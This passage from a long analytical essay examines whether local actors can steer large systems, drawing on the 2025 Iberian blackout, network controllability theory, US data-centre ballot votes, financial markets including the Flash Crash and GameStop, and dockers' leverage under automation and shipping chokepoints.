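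The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30 that morning, and the grid was also oscillating. French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) notes that this procedure also raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range. Operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch these manually and had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff did not have time to connect the rest.

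The collapse took less than half a minute:

- **12:32:57** The grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada, where a generator's transformer had tripped.
- **12:33:16** Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17** A further 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19** The frequency fell, and the peninsula lost step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

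The three large losses add up to about 2,000 MW, well within the 3,000 MW that the continent's reserves are meant to cover. But those reserves replace missing power and don't lower high voltage. Each generator that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic plans in Spain and Portugal cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but they couldn't stop this kind of failure and may have added to it, since lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

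The panel found no single cause. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that didn't respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, but generators could already switch off at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Some of the detail will probably remain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes that the owners of some generators had no fault records, so the panel couldn't establish why those generators had tripped, and it had trouble putting the events of the last few seconds in order.

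Whatever the missing details are, the blackout disrupted the grid but did not steer it. Power came back after about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, on essentially the same network. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, so the continental system absorbed even the loss of the whole Iberian Peninsula.

The inquiry into the blackout may still change the grid's direction. The panel recommended that generators respond to changes in voltage and use better protection settings, and that operators strengthen their defence plans. Grid operators and regulators wrote these recommendations, and the people at the plant in Granada where the first transformer tripped had no special part in them. Manual switching was too slow during the blackout, and the recommendations also favour faster, more automatic control of voltage, so there will probably be less manual switching in future.

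### Could a few well-placed points steer a network?

The formula seems to leave local action with little hope. There is a respectable counter-argument from network control theory, the mathematics of steering many connected parts by acting on some of them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes one would have to act on to bring a whole network from any state to any other. They called these driver nodes. One can find the smallest number in three steps:

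1. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first affects the second.
2. Select as many arrows as possible without selecting two that start at the same node or two that end at the same node.
3. Count the nodes that no selected arrow points to. Each needs a signal of its own. If there are none, one signal is enough.

In a chain of five nodes, every arrow can be selected, so one signal at the head steers all five. In a star, where a hub points to four other nodes, only one arrow can be selected, so four of the five nodes need their own signals. A signal at the hub reaches the other four but can't move any of them independently. Liu and colleagues found that in real networks the driver nodes, the ones that need their own signals, tend not to be hubs. Some gene networks needed signals at about 80% of their nodes, and the Texas power grid needed them at roughly a third.

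If this is right, a person in an obscure position could have great influence by acting only locally. But the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The network must be linear, meaning that twice the push has twice the effect. Whoever steers it must be able to send signals of any size, and must know the whole network to work out which signals to send. The theorem also assumes that no rival is trying to keep the network where it is.

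Researchers have criticized the counting of driver nodes on two grounds. Cowan and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, observed that real nodes usually drift back towards rest by themselves. Once the model includes this, a single signal fed into a suitable set of nodes is enough for almost any network to pass the controllability test, so passing tells us very little. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability Transition and Nonlocality in Network Control*, tried to calculate the steering signals for networks that pass the test. With too few driver nodes, the calculation failed in practice, and even a small change of state could require a long detour.

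The assumption about rivals is the hardest to meet on a real grid. A power station's owner can vary its output however she likes, but the frequency controllers will cancel the variation as a disturbance. To steer the frequency, she would have to exhaust the reserves or gain control of the set-point. The theory is right that power depends on position and that the most prominent position may not be the best, but it gives no reason to think that the operator who confirms repair plans is in a good position.

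### Forty-one votes on data centres

Residents can also refuse to host a larger system's projects. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and another five approved outright bans.

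Most local votes on data centers are legally binding. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year. Nine were advisory, and the other 29 would decide laws, zoning or agreements with developers. Residents put 31 of the 38 on the ballot by petition. A binding vote ranks far above a public hearing on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

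The voters clearly influenced what happens to land in their own towns. Whether they changed the wider build-out depends on what developers do next. Developers could cancel a blocked project, move it to the next county, or split it into buildings that each use just under 25 MW. A month after the vote, it is too early to know which they will do, and the vote tallies don't show what happens to the projects. The country will have absorbed none of the change if no blocked megawatts reappear elsewhere, and 90% of it if nine out of ten do, like a feedback loop with a gain of nine.

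Moving the data centre would give the residents only part of what they wanted. Trapnell lists their worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids and utilities. The noise would stop, but a data centre three counties away may well draw on the same power stations, in which case it could raise the residents' electricity bills almost as much as one nearby.

The system may absorb less here than in the control room, because no controller keeps the number of data centres fixed. A large data centre also needs land, water and a strong grid connection, which not every county can offer. Each refusal leaves developers fewer places to build, so a hundred towns refusing might have more than a hundred times the effect of one. But 41 measures cover a very small part of the United States, and developers have plenty of other towns to ask. Ohio and Illinois each already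 have more than 200 data centres in operation.

Following each blocked project for a few years would show how many moved. Comparing how much capacity gets built in states with many local bans and in similar states with few would also help. Even these methods could miss an effect of the votes on politicians. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue in his successful campaign for the Senate in Ohio, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. A statewide ban would also prevent developers from moving to the next county, although they could still go to Indiana.

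## When many small actions add up: financial markets

Markets are the best place to look for local decisions that add up to a change of direction. Nobody holds the price of tin at a set-point, for example, the way controllers hold a grid's frequency. If a thousand factories learn to use less tin, the price falls and may stay low for years, and some mines close.

### Hayek and the price of tin

The classic case for local action is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning. He wrote that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a half-empty ship, another of an idle machine. Statistics combine these facts and lose the details that made them useful, so even a well-informed planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

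The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and he can learn just enough from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people who use tin buy less of it or switch to something else. That raises the price of the substitutes, then of the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know why, and "the whole acts as one market" even though nobody in it can see all of it.

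If Hayek is right, people who know only their own circumstances together determine where the world's tin goes. In his account the market coordinates them, but none of them chooses the result, and they usually don't know why they are doing what they do. The result also depends on what people can pay, so someone with no money has no effect on the price, however badly she wants something.

In Hayek's account, markets also absorb local changes. He attributes the steady flow of goods to "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", which is good for customers but leaves A with little influence.

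Hayek's argument doesn't require the "man on the spot" to be human. Software that tracks every warehouse and ship can gather a good deal of information about particular times and places, and trading programs already respond to prices faster than people do. His case for spreading decisions out is much stronger than his case for leaving them to humans. The latter rests on the idea that the market is supposed to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A program may guess what a person wants, but it still has to find out from that person.

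### Does one purchase matter?

Even if a million choices together move a market, any single one may have no effect. Philosophers have debated whether this is so mainly using examples from shopping, because the question affects whether a person has reason to avoid products made in harmful ways.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues from thresholds. Suppose a shop reorders shirts in cases of 1,000. Most purchases change nothing, since the shop would have ordered the same number of cases anyway, but one in every thousand triggers an order for another case. A buyer who has no idea where the count stands can work out her expected effect:

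1/1,000 × 1,000 shirts = 1 shirt

She will almost certainly make no difference, but the rare case in which she does is large enough to make up for it.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that real supply chains contain buffers and waste, which can make the true chance far lower. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post on the philosopher Julia Nefsky's survey of the debate, presents this as a point about information. A buyer who learns enough about the buffers can be much more confident that she is far from any threshold than she could be from the raw average alone.

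Suppose the shop sells about 10,000 shirts a month, with a standard deviation of 100. The manager orders ten cases whenever sales fall between 9,500 and 10,500, and throws away any surplus or covers any shortfall from spare stock. One shirt could change the order only if sales were five standard deviations from the average. If sales follow a bell curve, the calculation is as follows.

| Standard deviation of monthly sales | Where the order changes | Chance that one purchase tips it | Expected effect |
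|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At 9,500 and 10,500 | About 1 in 34 million | 0.00003 shirts |
| 100 | At 10,000 | About 1 in 250 | 4 shirts |
| 500 | Every 1,000 shirts, wherever that falls | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 shirt |

Budolfson is right about the first row, but only for a buyer who knows both where the thresholds are and how steady sales are. If sales vary more, as in the last row, Kagan's answer is again correct to within 2%, even for a buyer who knows exactly where the thresholds are. Ordinary shoppers know very little about either, so Kagan's figure seems the better default for them. Shareholders and voters are often in the situation Budolfson describes, because they can see in advance that a motion will lose by, say, 40 points.

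Both calculations leave out the reactions of other buyers. If one person doesn't buy a shirt, the price falls slightly and someone else buys a little more. Let L be how strongly buyers respond to price, divided by how strongly producers do. Giving up one shirt then cuts production by 1/(1 + L) shirts, which has the same form as the thermostat formula. If buyers and producers respond equally, production falls by half a shirt.

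For shares, the effect is much smaller in the short run. A company rarely issues or cancels shares because of a day's trading, so L is very large. When a saver sells her oil shares, someone else buys them and the company pumps as much oil as before. She has an effect only if enough people sell to hold the price down until the company needs to raise new money.

### From a tap on a phone to a trade

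An exchange's computer keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book. It matches the orders with the best prices first, and when prices are equal, it usually matches the earliest order first. Someone who sends a market order accepts whatever price is available, while someone who sends a limit order sets the worst price they will accept.

A fund that sends a very large order all at once moves the price against itself. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarizes an official American report, lists the fund's options: hire an intermediary, enter orders by hand, or use an algorithm that splits the order up by price, time or volume. Software now matches practically all buy and sell orders and does much of the other work of trading. Common estimates attribute about half of American share trading to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs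 buy and sell within fractions of a second, though definitions vary.

Most of these programs follow fairly simple rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, examined newer AI in its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It found little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading, but firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. The Board considers it impractical for people to monitor such agents in real time as their use grows.

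The Board also worries that firms relying on the same models and data will buy and sell together. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found "little empirical evidence" that this had affected markets so far, but few authorities had looked. Of the 28 responses to its survey, only a few described any data collection on correlated behaviour, and no authority gathered AI data more than once a year. The Board does cite a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volume and price movements differed during ChatGPT outages. Enough investors may already rely on ChatGPT for an outage to affect trading. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 2026), Andrew Bailey, the Board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, warned about frontier AI and a possible disorderly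 fall in markets.

Correlation would also undermine Hayek's argument. Prices are informative because people who know different things trade on what they know. If a million savers all followed the same assistant's advice, their combined orders would probably move prices more than before, but those prices would reflect only the assistant's opinion. Each saver would still be free to ignore the advice, as Anthropic's testers were free to reject a dangerous command.

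### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Markets had been falling all day over Greek debt when, at 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund wanted to protect shares it already owned. MarketWatch gives the sequence:

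1. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the same fund had worked partly by hand and used algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time they took 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, then began to sell them again, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more.
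3. All this trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Volume was a bad measure of how much the market could take, and had the same effect as a faulty thermometer on a heating system.
4. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy it shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's algorithm went on selling until 2:51.

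A second crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. Many of these were small investors' orders. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. According to CNN Money (2010), the fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value.

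The fund disrupted the market but didn't steer it. It caused only part of the disruption, since it sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers sold in the crucial 13 minutes. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the three days before. Small investors only took part. Some had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, so they added to the falls without deciding anything that afternoon.

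The people who withdrew are the most relevant to the question of local action, because their separate decisions added up to an outcome none of them wanted. Any one firm could stop trading without much effect, and stopping was a sensible precaution, but when many firms stopped together, shares had no buyers.

Regulators made the lasting changes. From June 2010, they paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and in September they extended the rule to more shares. They later replaced it with price bands that move with each share's price, and changed the market-wide halts to begin when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Those market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. A five-second pause mainly gives programs time to reset, but 15 minutes is long enough for people to find out what has happened and change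 their minds.

### GameStop

In January 2021, small investors bought shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, after months of discussion on Reddit and Twitter. They included dentists and college students, according to Fortune (2021). The number of accounts trading the share daily rose from under 10,000 to almost 900,000 within the month, and the price rose about 2,700% between 8 and 28 January (Fox Business, *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*, citing the market regulator's study).

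Most of these people had very little money in the market. According to a House Financial Services Committee memorandum, the median account at Robinhood, a broker popular with beginners, held less than $240, and the average account held about $5,000. If all 900,000 accounts had averaged $5,000, they would have held $4.5 billion in total, slightly more than the sale at the centre of the Flash Crash.

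A popular explanation attributes less of the rise in GameStop's price to small investors and more to hedge funds. The funds had sold the share short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. As the price rose, they had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher. The regulator's staff found that this happened but made up only a small fraction of the buying, and the price stayed high after its direct effects should have faded. Larger investors also traded the share, so small investors weren't solely responsible for the rise, but their demand seems to have mattered a great deal.

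So small actors steered the price, at least for a while, and had some effect on the company. GameStop raised about $1.7 billion by issuing new shares in April and June 2021, which it could hardly have done at the old price. This is the exception to the rule about selling oil shares, because here the supply of shares responded. But although the buyers agreed on wanting a higher price, they had no common view of what GameStop should do with the money.

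Their power also depended on brokers' willingness to pass on their orders. On 28 January, Robinhood and several other brokers stopped customers from buying more GameStop shares while still letting them sell, after the clearing house that guarantees trades demanded much larger deposits. The share closed 44% lower that day. The regulator's later report made no specific policy recommendations, according to Axios' *SEC debunks conspiracy theories about meme stock mania* (2021), so the buyers affected the rules less than the Flash Crash had.

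### Votes that come with other people's savings

When the saver in the imagined region picked a pension fund at lunch, she probably bought tiny pieces of hundreds of companies. Shares carry votes on directors, executive pay and mergers. These votes affect a company's direction much more directly than a day's trading does, but in most funds the manager casts them. In the late 2010s, the three largest American managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

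Suppose a fund holds 8% of a company on behalf of a million savers. A motion to cut the company's emissions gets 48% of the vote and fails, with the fund's 8% among the votes against. If 70% of the savers favoured the motion and the manager had split the fund's votes in that proportion, it would have passed with 53.6%. The savers' money supplied the deciding votes, but the manager chose how to cast them without regard to the savers' opinions.

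A dissatisfied saver can switch funds, but if the new fund tracks the same index, her money stays in the same companies and only the person voting changes. Managers still care about losing customers, and in the early 2020s the largest began letting some investors choose among ready-made voting policies. A saver could have more influence by choosing a policy once than by receiving thousands of separate ballots she would never read.

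Persuading the managers can work very well. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three of Exxon's twelve board seats because large fund managers backed its candidates. It had campaigned for Exxon to prepare for a world that uses less oil. Two years later, Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a big American oil producer, for about $60 billion. The campaign changed the board, but its effect on the company's direction is less clear. The savers whose shares decided the election mostly had no say in it.

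### When small choices become a direction

Local choices add up to a direction only if people want roughly the same thing and that thing concerns the direction itself. The sellers in the Flash Crash had plenty of money and a market that combined their orders within seconds, but they had no common purpose. GameStop's buyers shared the goal of a higher price, and they mainly changed the price.

People also need a way to combine their choices, such as elections for voters or prices for buyers. People with savings in a fund may well agree with one another about emissions, but without a way to collect their views, a million of them can't outweigh one fund manager.

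Finally, whoever runs the channel must be obliged to count what people submit through it. Companies must count shareholders' votes, whereas a broker can stop accepting orders. The binding ballots on data centres met all these conditions, at least within each town, because residents shared an aim, the ballot added up their choices, and officials had to respect the result.

Automation could reduce people's influence on financial markets even if the markets keep working perfectly. Most people's influence there comes from money they earned, so it may not last once their work is no longer needed.

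## Leverage from being needed: ports and shipping

People whose work others need can have influence without a vote or a share, because they can stop working. Leverage is the ability to influence others because they would lose something if you stopped cooperating, and it grows with how much they would lose.

The docker in the imagined port can influence his employers without a formal rule, whereas a vote has an effect because a rule obliges someone to count it. Even if his employers keep him off every committee, they have to think about what happens if he stays at home. But a union has no leverage if the port runs just as well during a strike, even with a seat on every committee. Leverage can also work without anyone using it. For example, a manager may never order a new crane because he expects a strike over it.

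### What the dockers are worth

Game theorists can measure how much a participant is needed with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the participants arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the extra money that those present can earn once that participant has arrived. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of arrival. It is zero for a null player, a participant who never adds anything to what the others can earn.

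Suppose a port earns 40 without dockers and 100 with them, while dockers without a port earn nothing.

1. If the owner arrives first, the dockers raise earnings from 40 to 100, so they get credit for 60.
2. If the dockers arrive first, they get no credit, because there is no port for them to work in yet.
3. The two orders are equally likely, so the dockers' value is (60 + 0) / 2 = 30.

Now let the owner buy better machines.

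| Earnings without dockers | What a strike costs the port | Dockers' value | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The dockers may be working just as hard in the second row as in the first, but their value has fallen because machines could do more without them. Workers can therefore lose leverage to automation before any of them lose their jobs.

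The dockers' leverage depends less on their number than on whether they act together. Suppose they split into two teams that bargain separately, and either team could run the port alone. A strike by one team would then cost the owner nothing, and the teams would be worth 10 each, or 20 in total instead of 30. Now suppose instead that automation replaces everyone except ten crane mechanics, without whom earnings fall back to 40. Together, the mechanics are worth 30, as much as the whole workforce was before. Partial automation can therefore concentrate leverage in a few people, at least until someone automates their work too.

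The Shapley value is an average and doesn't predict what a strike will win. For example, it doesn't account for how long each party can hold out, which is longer for a union with a strike fund or a customer with a full warehouse.

### Coal, oil and the vote

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that leverage of this kind helped create mass democracy. By the late 19th century, industrial countries depended on coal, and most of it passed through a few bottlenecks. Miners cut it underground, where supervisors rarely saw them. Railwaymen hauled it along a handful of main lines, and dockers loaded it onto ships. A stoppage by any of these groups could halt factories and trains across a country. Mitchell credits this power with much of the pressure that won workers the vote and social insurance in the decades around the First World War.

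In Mitchell's account, oil weakened the workers who mined and moved coal. An oil field needs fewer workers than a coal mine, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines replaced many of the railwaymen. Tankers can change destination at sea, so a company that loses one source can often send oil from another. Mitchell also argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken its coal unions.

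Historians have objected that he explains too much politics by the type of fuel. In *Carbon Technocracy* (2021), Victor Seow follows the huge Fushun colliery in Manchuria, which served Japanese imperial rule and then Chinese Communist rule without bringing democracy under either. The timing doesn't always fit either, since France gave all men the vote in 1848, before coal dominated its economy. Oil workers have also sometimes had enormous leverage. In late 1978 a strike in Iran's oil industry cut the country's exports to almost nothing and helped bring down the Shah.

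British coal miners had less leverage in 1984 than a decade earlier. Their work was still essential, but the government could do without it for longer. In the winter of 1973–74, action by the miners forced the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over it and lost office. By the time the miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations. The stations also burned more oil during the strike, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted a year, but the electricity supply continued and the miners lost.

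Mitchell is probably right that bottlenecks gave workers power, but is less convincing on how much of democracy that power explains. Employers and governments can remove a bottleneck once they know where it is.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten leaders' hold on power. A government funded by income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these make its taxpayers more productive. If AI does the work, revenue comes from the companies that own the AI, and the government no longer gets that return on schools. Kulveit and colleagues would call this a loss of implicit alignment.

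The intelligence curse is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens less well than countries with more varied economies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence on its own, because the World Bank passage it quotes attributes the poverty to decades of conflict and authoritarian rule.

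It takes a more informative comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, but only Equatorial Guinea's ruler neglected his people. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

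Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to buy support. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an automated state. A ruler who gives in to a threat can break his promises when it passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

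Norway has escaped the curse another way. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic ones did not. If AI wealth works the same way, the institutions a country has when the wealth arrives matter a great deal.

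Researchers also dispute the curse itself. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken over income that used to go to foreign companies. So the analogy supports a modest version of the argument, in which a ruler who doesn't need people has one less reason to treat them well, but how he acts depends on whether anything else restrains him.

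In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that having jobs would not be enough to keep people safe, because the jobs that survive may be ones that nobody depends on. If all the world's podcasters or personal chefs went on strike, he writes, nothing would happen. In his account, a group has power if it can coordinate and either has weapons or does vital work. Office workers in a country like France have been free-riding on the power of the lorry drivers and dockers who can shut the country down.

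Borretti admits that this claim is hard to falsify, since it is consistent with democracy looking perfectly healthy until machines replace the last vital workers. He also raises the good counterexample of retired people, who do no paid work yet are among the most powerful voters in every Western country. Their power might last because institutions are robust, or because workers expect to retire one day. The second reason wouldn't protect anyone if nobody worked.

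### How much of shipping runs by itself

Ports are still far from running without people. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 automated container terminals, with about 4% of the world's capacity, and found them generally no more productive than ordinary ones. China has opened several very large automated terminals in the past decade, but the typical port still relies heavily on dockers.

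Automation has spread unevenly within terminals. Driverless vehicles can carry containers across the quay, and automatic cranes can stack them. Unloading a ship is harder to automate because the ship moves with the water, so operators often control the cranes remotely. People still do most of the lashing (securing containers to the deck with steel rods). They also repair the cranes, so the imagined docker's job is one of the likelier ones to last.

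Software already suggests ships' routes, speeds and ways of loading cargo, but the captain has the final say on safety. Shipping employed about 1.9 million seafarers in 2021, according to an industry estimate. Some ships can steer themselves. In 2022 the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* began short coastal trips, and the gas carrier *Prism Courage* covered about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage under automatic navigation, both with crews on board. Crews are also needed for work other than steering, such as repairing the engine on a voyage of several weeks.

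The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, sorts autonomous ships into four degrees, from a crewed ship with some automatic functions to one that makes its own decisions. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. Its members agreed that every ship must have a human master, who doesn't have to be on board. This requirement keeps a human in the procedure but doesn't guarantee that person any leverage. A captain who refuses to sail from a distant port can delay a ship for days, whereas a company could replace a master working on shore with someone at the next desk.

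### Three days without dockers

On 1 October 2024, dockers on the American East and Gulf Coasts began their first coast-wide strike since 1977. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), wanted higher pay and protection from automation. It was bargaining with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminals and port associations. The strike lasted three days. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025) reports that it ended with a tentative deal on wages. The two sides extended the rest of the old contract until 15 January and kept arguing about automation.

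The wage deal raises the top basic rate by 62%, from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. Before the strike, the employers had offered nearly 50%. By contrast, workers' seats on German company boards barely changed wages. The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a group can get much more when the other side can't manage a week without it.

Automation was harder to settle. Talks broke down in mid-November over semi-automated cranes that stack containers in the yard. Dennis Daggett, one of the union's leaders, wrote that these machines did 95% of their work automatically (Recycling Today, 2025). In December, President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and came out against port automation (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). Daggett credited Trump's support with helping to secure the deal, so the strike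 threat alone does not explain it. In February 2025, nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract.

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030. Its main rules on automation are:

- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction". They also may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
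- Before buying most other new technology, an employer must negotiate staffing with the union. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
- New yard cranes may be remote-controlled, but a union member must control the container's movements when the crane serves a ship or a lorry. Each crane needs at least one operator whenever ships and lorries are both being served.
- A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

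The previous contract already banned full automation, S&P Global (2023) reported. The union had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, but the new contract allows an arbitrator to impose semi-automation. The deadlines add up to about seven months, plus the hearing. So the dockers can delay and shape most new machines, but can block only fully automated ones.

Even so, the dockers have influenced the ports' direction, because for six years the contract limits what the owners can build. It doesn't give the dockers a say in which ports expand or whose cargo goes first.

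Requiring one operator per crane protects jobs, but banning the purchase of cranes that can run without an operator protects leverage better. If a crane could run without its operator, the owner would lose little when she went on strike except the legal right to run it. Under a ban, the owner wouldn't have such a crane to switch on during a strike. If the ports were full of nearly automatic cranes by 2030, the union could enter the next negotiation with all its members employed but with much less leverage.

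By contrast, West Coast dockers agreed to a contract that forbids their union to interfere with labour-saving devices and explicitly allows robotic technology, as the employers' association (PMA) emphasises in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025).

The ILA has accepted money in exchange for its consent before. Shipping containers threatened most of the work of packing and unpacking cargo on the docks, and in 1960 an arbitration board ordered payments of between 35 cents and a dollar per ton, depending on the ship, on containers that outside workers had packed or unpacked. USMX and the ILA still provide for these royalties 66 years later. Dockers thus used leverage they were about to lose to secure an income that outlasted it. But they have had to renew the arrangement with each contract, and they could still strike each time.

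### Holding a strait instead of a job

A group can also impose huge costs on shipping, without working in the industry, if it controls a place ships have to pass through. If that control gave people lasting leverage, it might matter less whether anyone needed their work. Three disruptions since 2021 suggest when such control gives lasting leverage.

On 23 March 2021 the *Ever Given*, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground across the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. More than 400 ships queued, and some others sailed round Africa. Nobody could use the blockage to bargain, because nobody had caused it on purpose or could offer to end it in return for something. Only the canal authority gained a concession, by holding the ship for another three months until the owner and insurers agreed to pay compensation.

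In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea, demanding that Israel end its war in Gaza. In the first two months of 2024, trade through the Suez Canal was about half what it had been a year earlier, while trade round the Cape of Good Hope rose by roughly three-quarters. The detour was expensive and added ten days or more to a typical voyage between Asia and Europe, but the goods arrived. In May 2025 the United States promised to stop bombing the Houthis if they left American ships alone. This mostly gave the Houthis relief from bombing that their own attacks had provoked, and the war in Gaza continued for months after the deal.

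The Strait of Hormuz is harder to avoid because it is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran blocked it after the United States and Israel began attacking the country in late February 2026. On 16 July, three commodity vessels crossed, compared with an average of 125 vessels a day before the war, according to MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026).

Yet oil kept moving through the strait. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite tracking detected 0.6 tankers a day in the week to 11 October, 99% fewer than before the war. But crude exports through the strait in the week to 7 October were only about 40% below their earlier level. Tankers were crossing under naval escort or shuttling oil to other ships, and many had switched off the transponders that trackers rely on. The price of hiring a supertanker from the Gulf to Asia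 reached a record of nearly $1.4 million a day.

| | Suez, 2021 | Red Sea, 2023–25 | Hormuz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of traffic | All of it, for six days | About half of Suez trade in early 2024 | About 40% of crude exports in early October |
| Way round | Wait, or go round Africa | Go round Africa | No other sea route; escorts, shuttles and some pipelines |
| Main demand | None | An end to the war in Gaza | Compensation and an end to sanctions and threats |
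| Concession | Compensation for the canal authority | A halt to American bombing | A temporary end to the American blockade |

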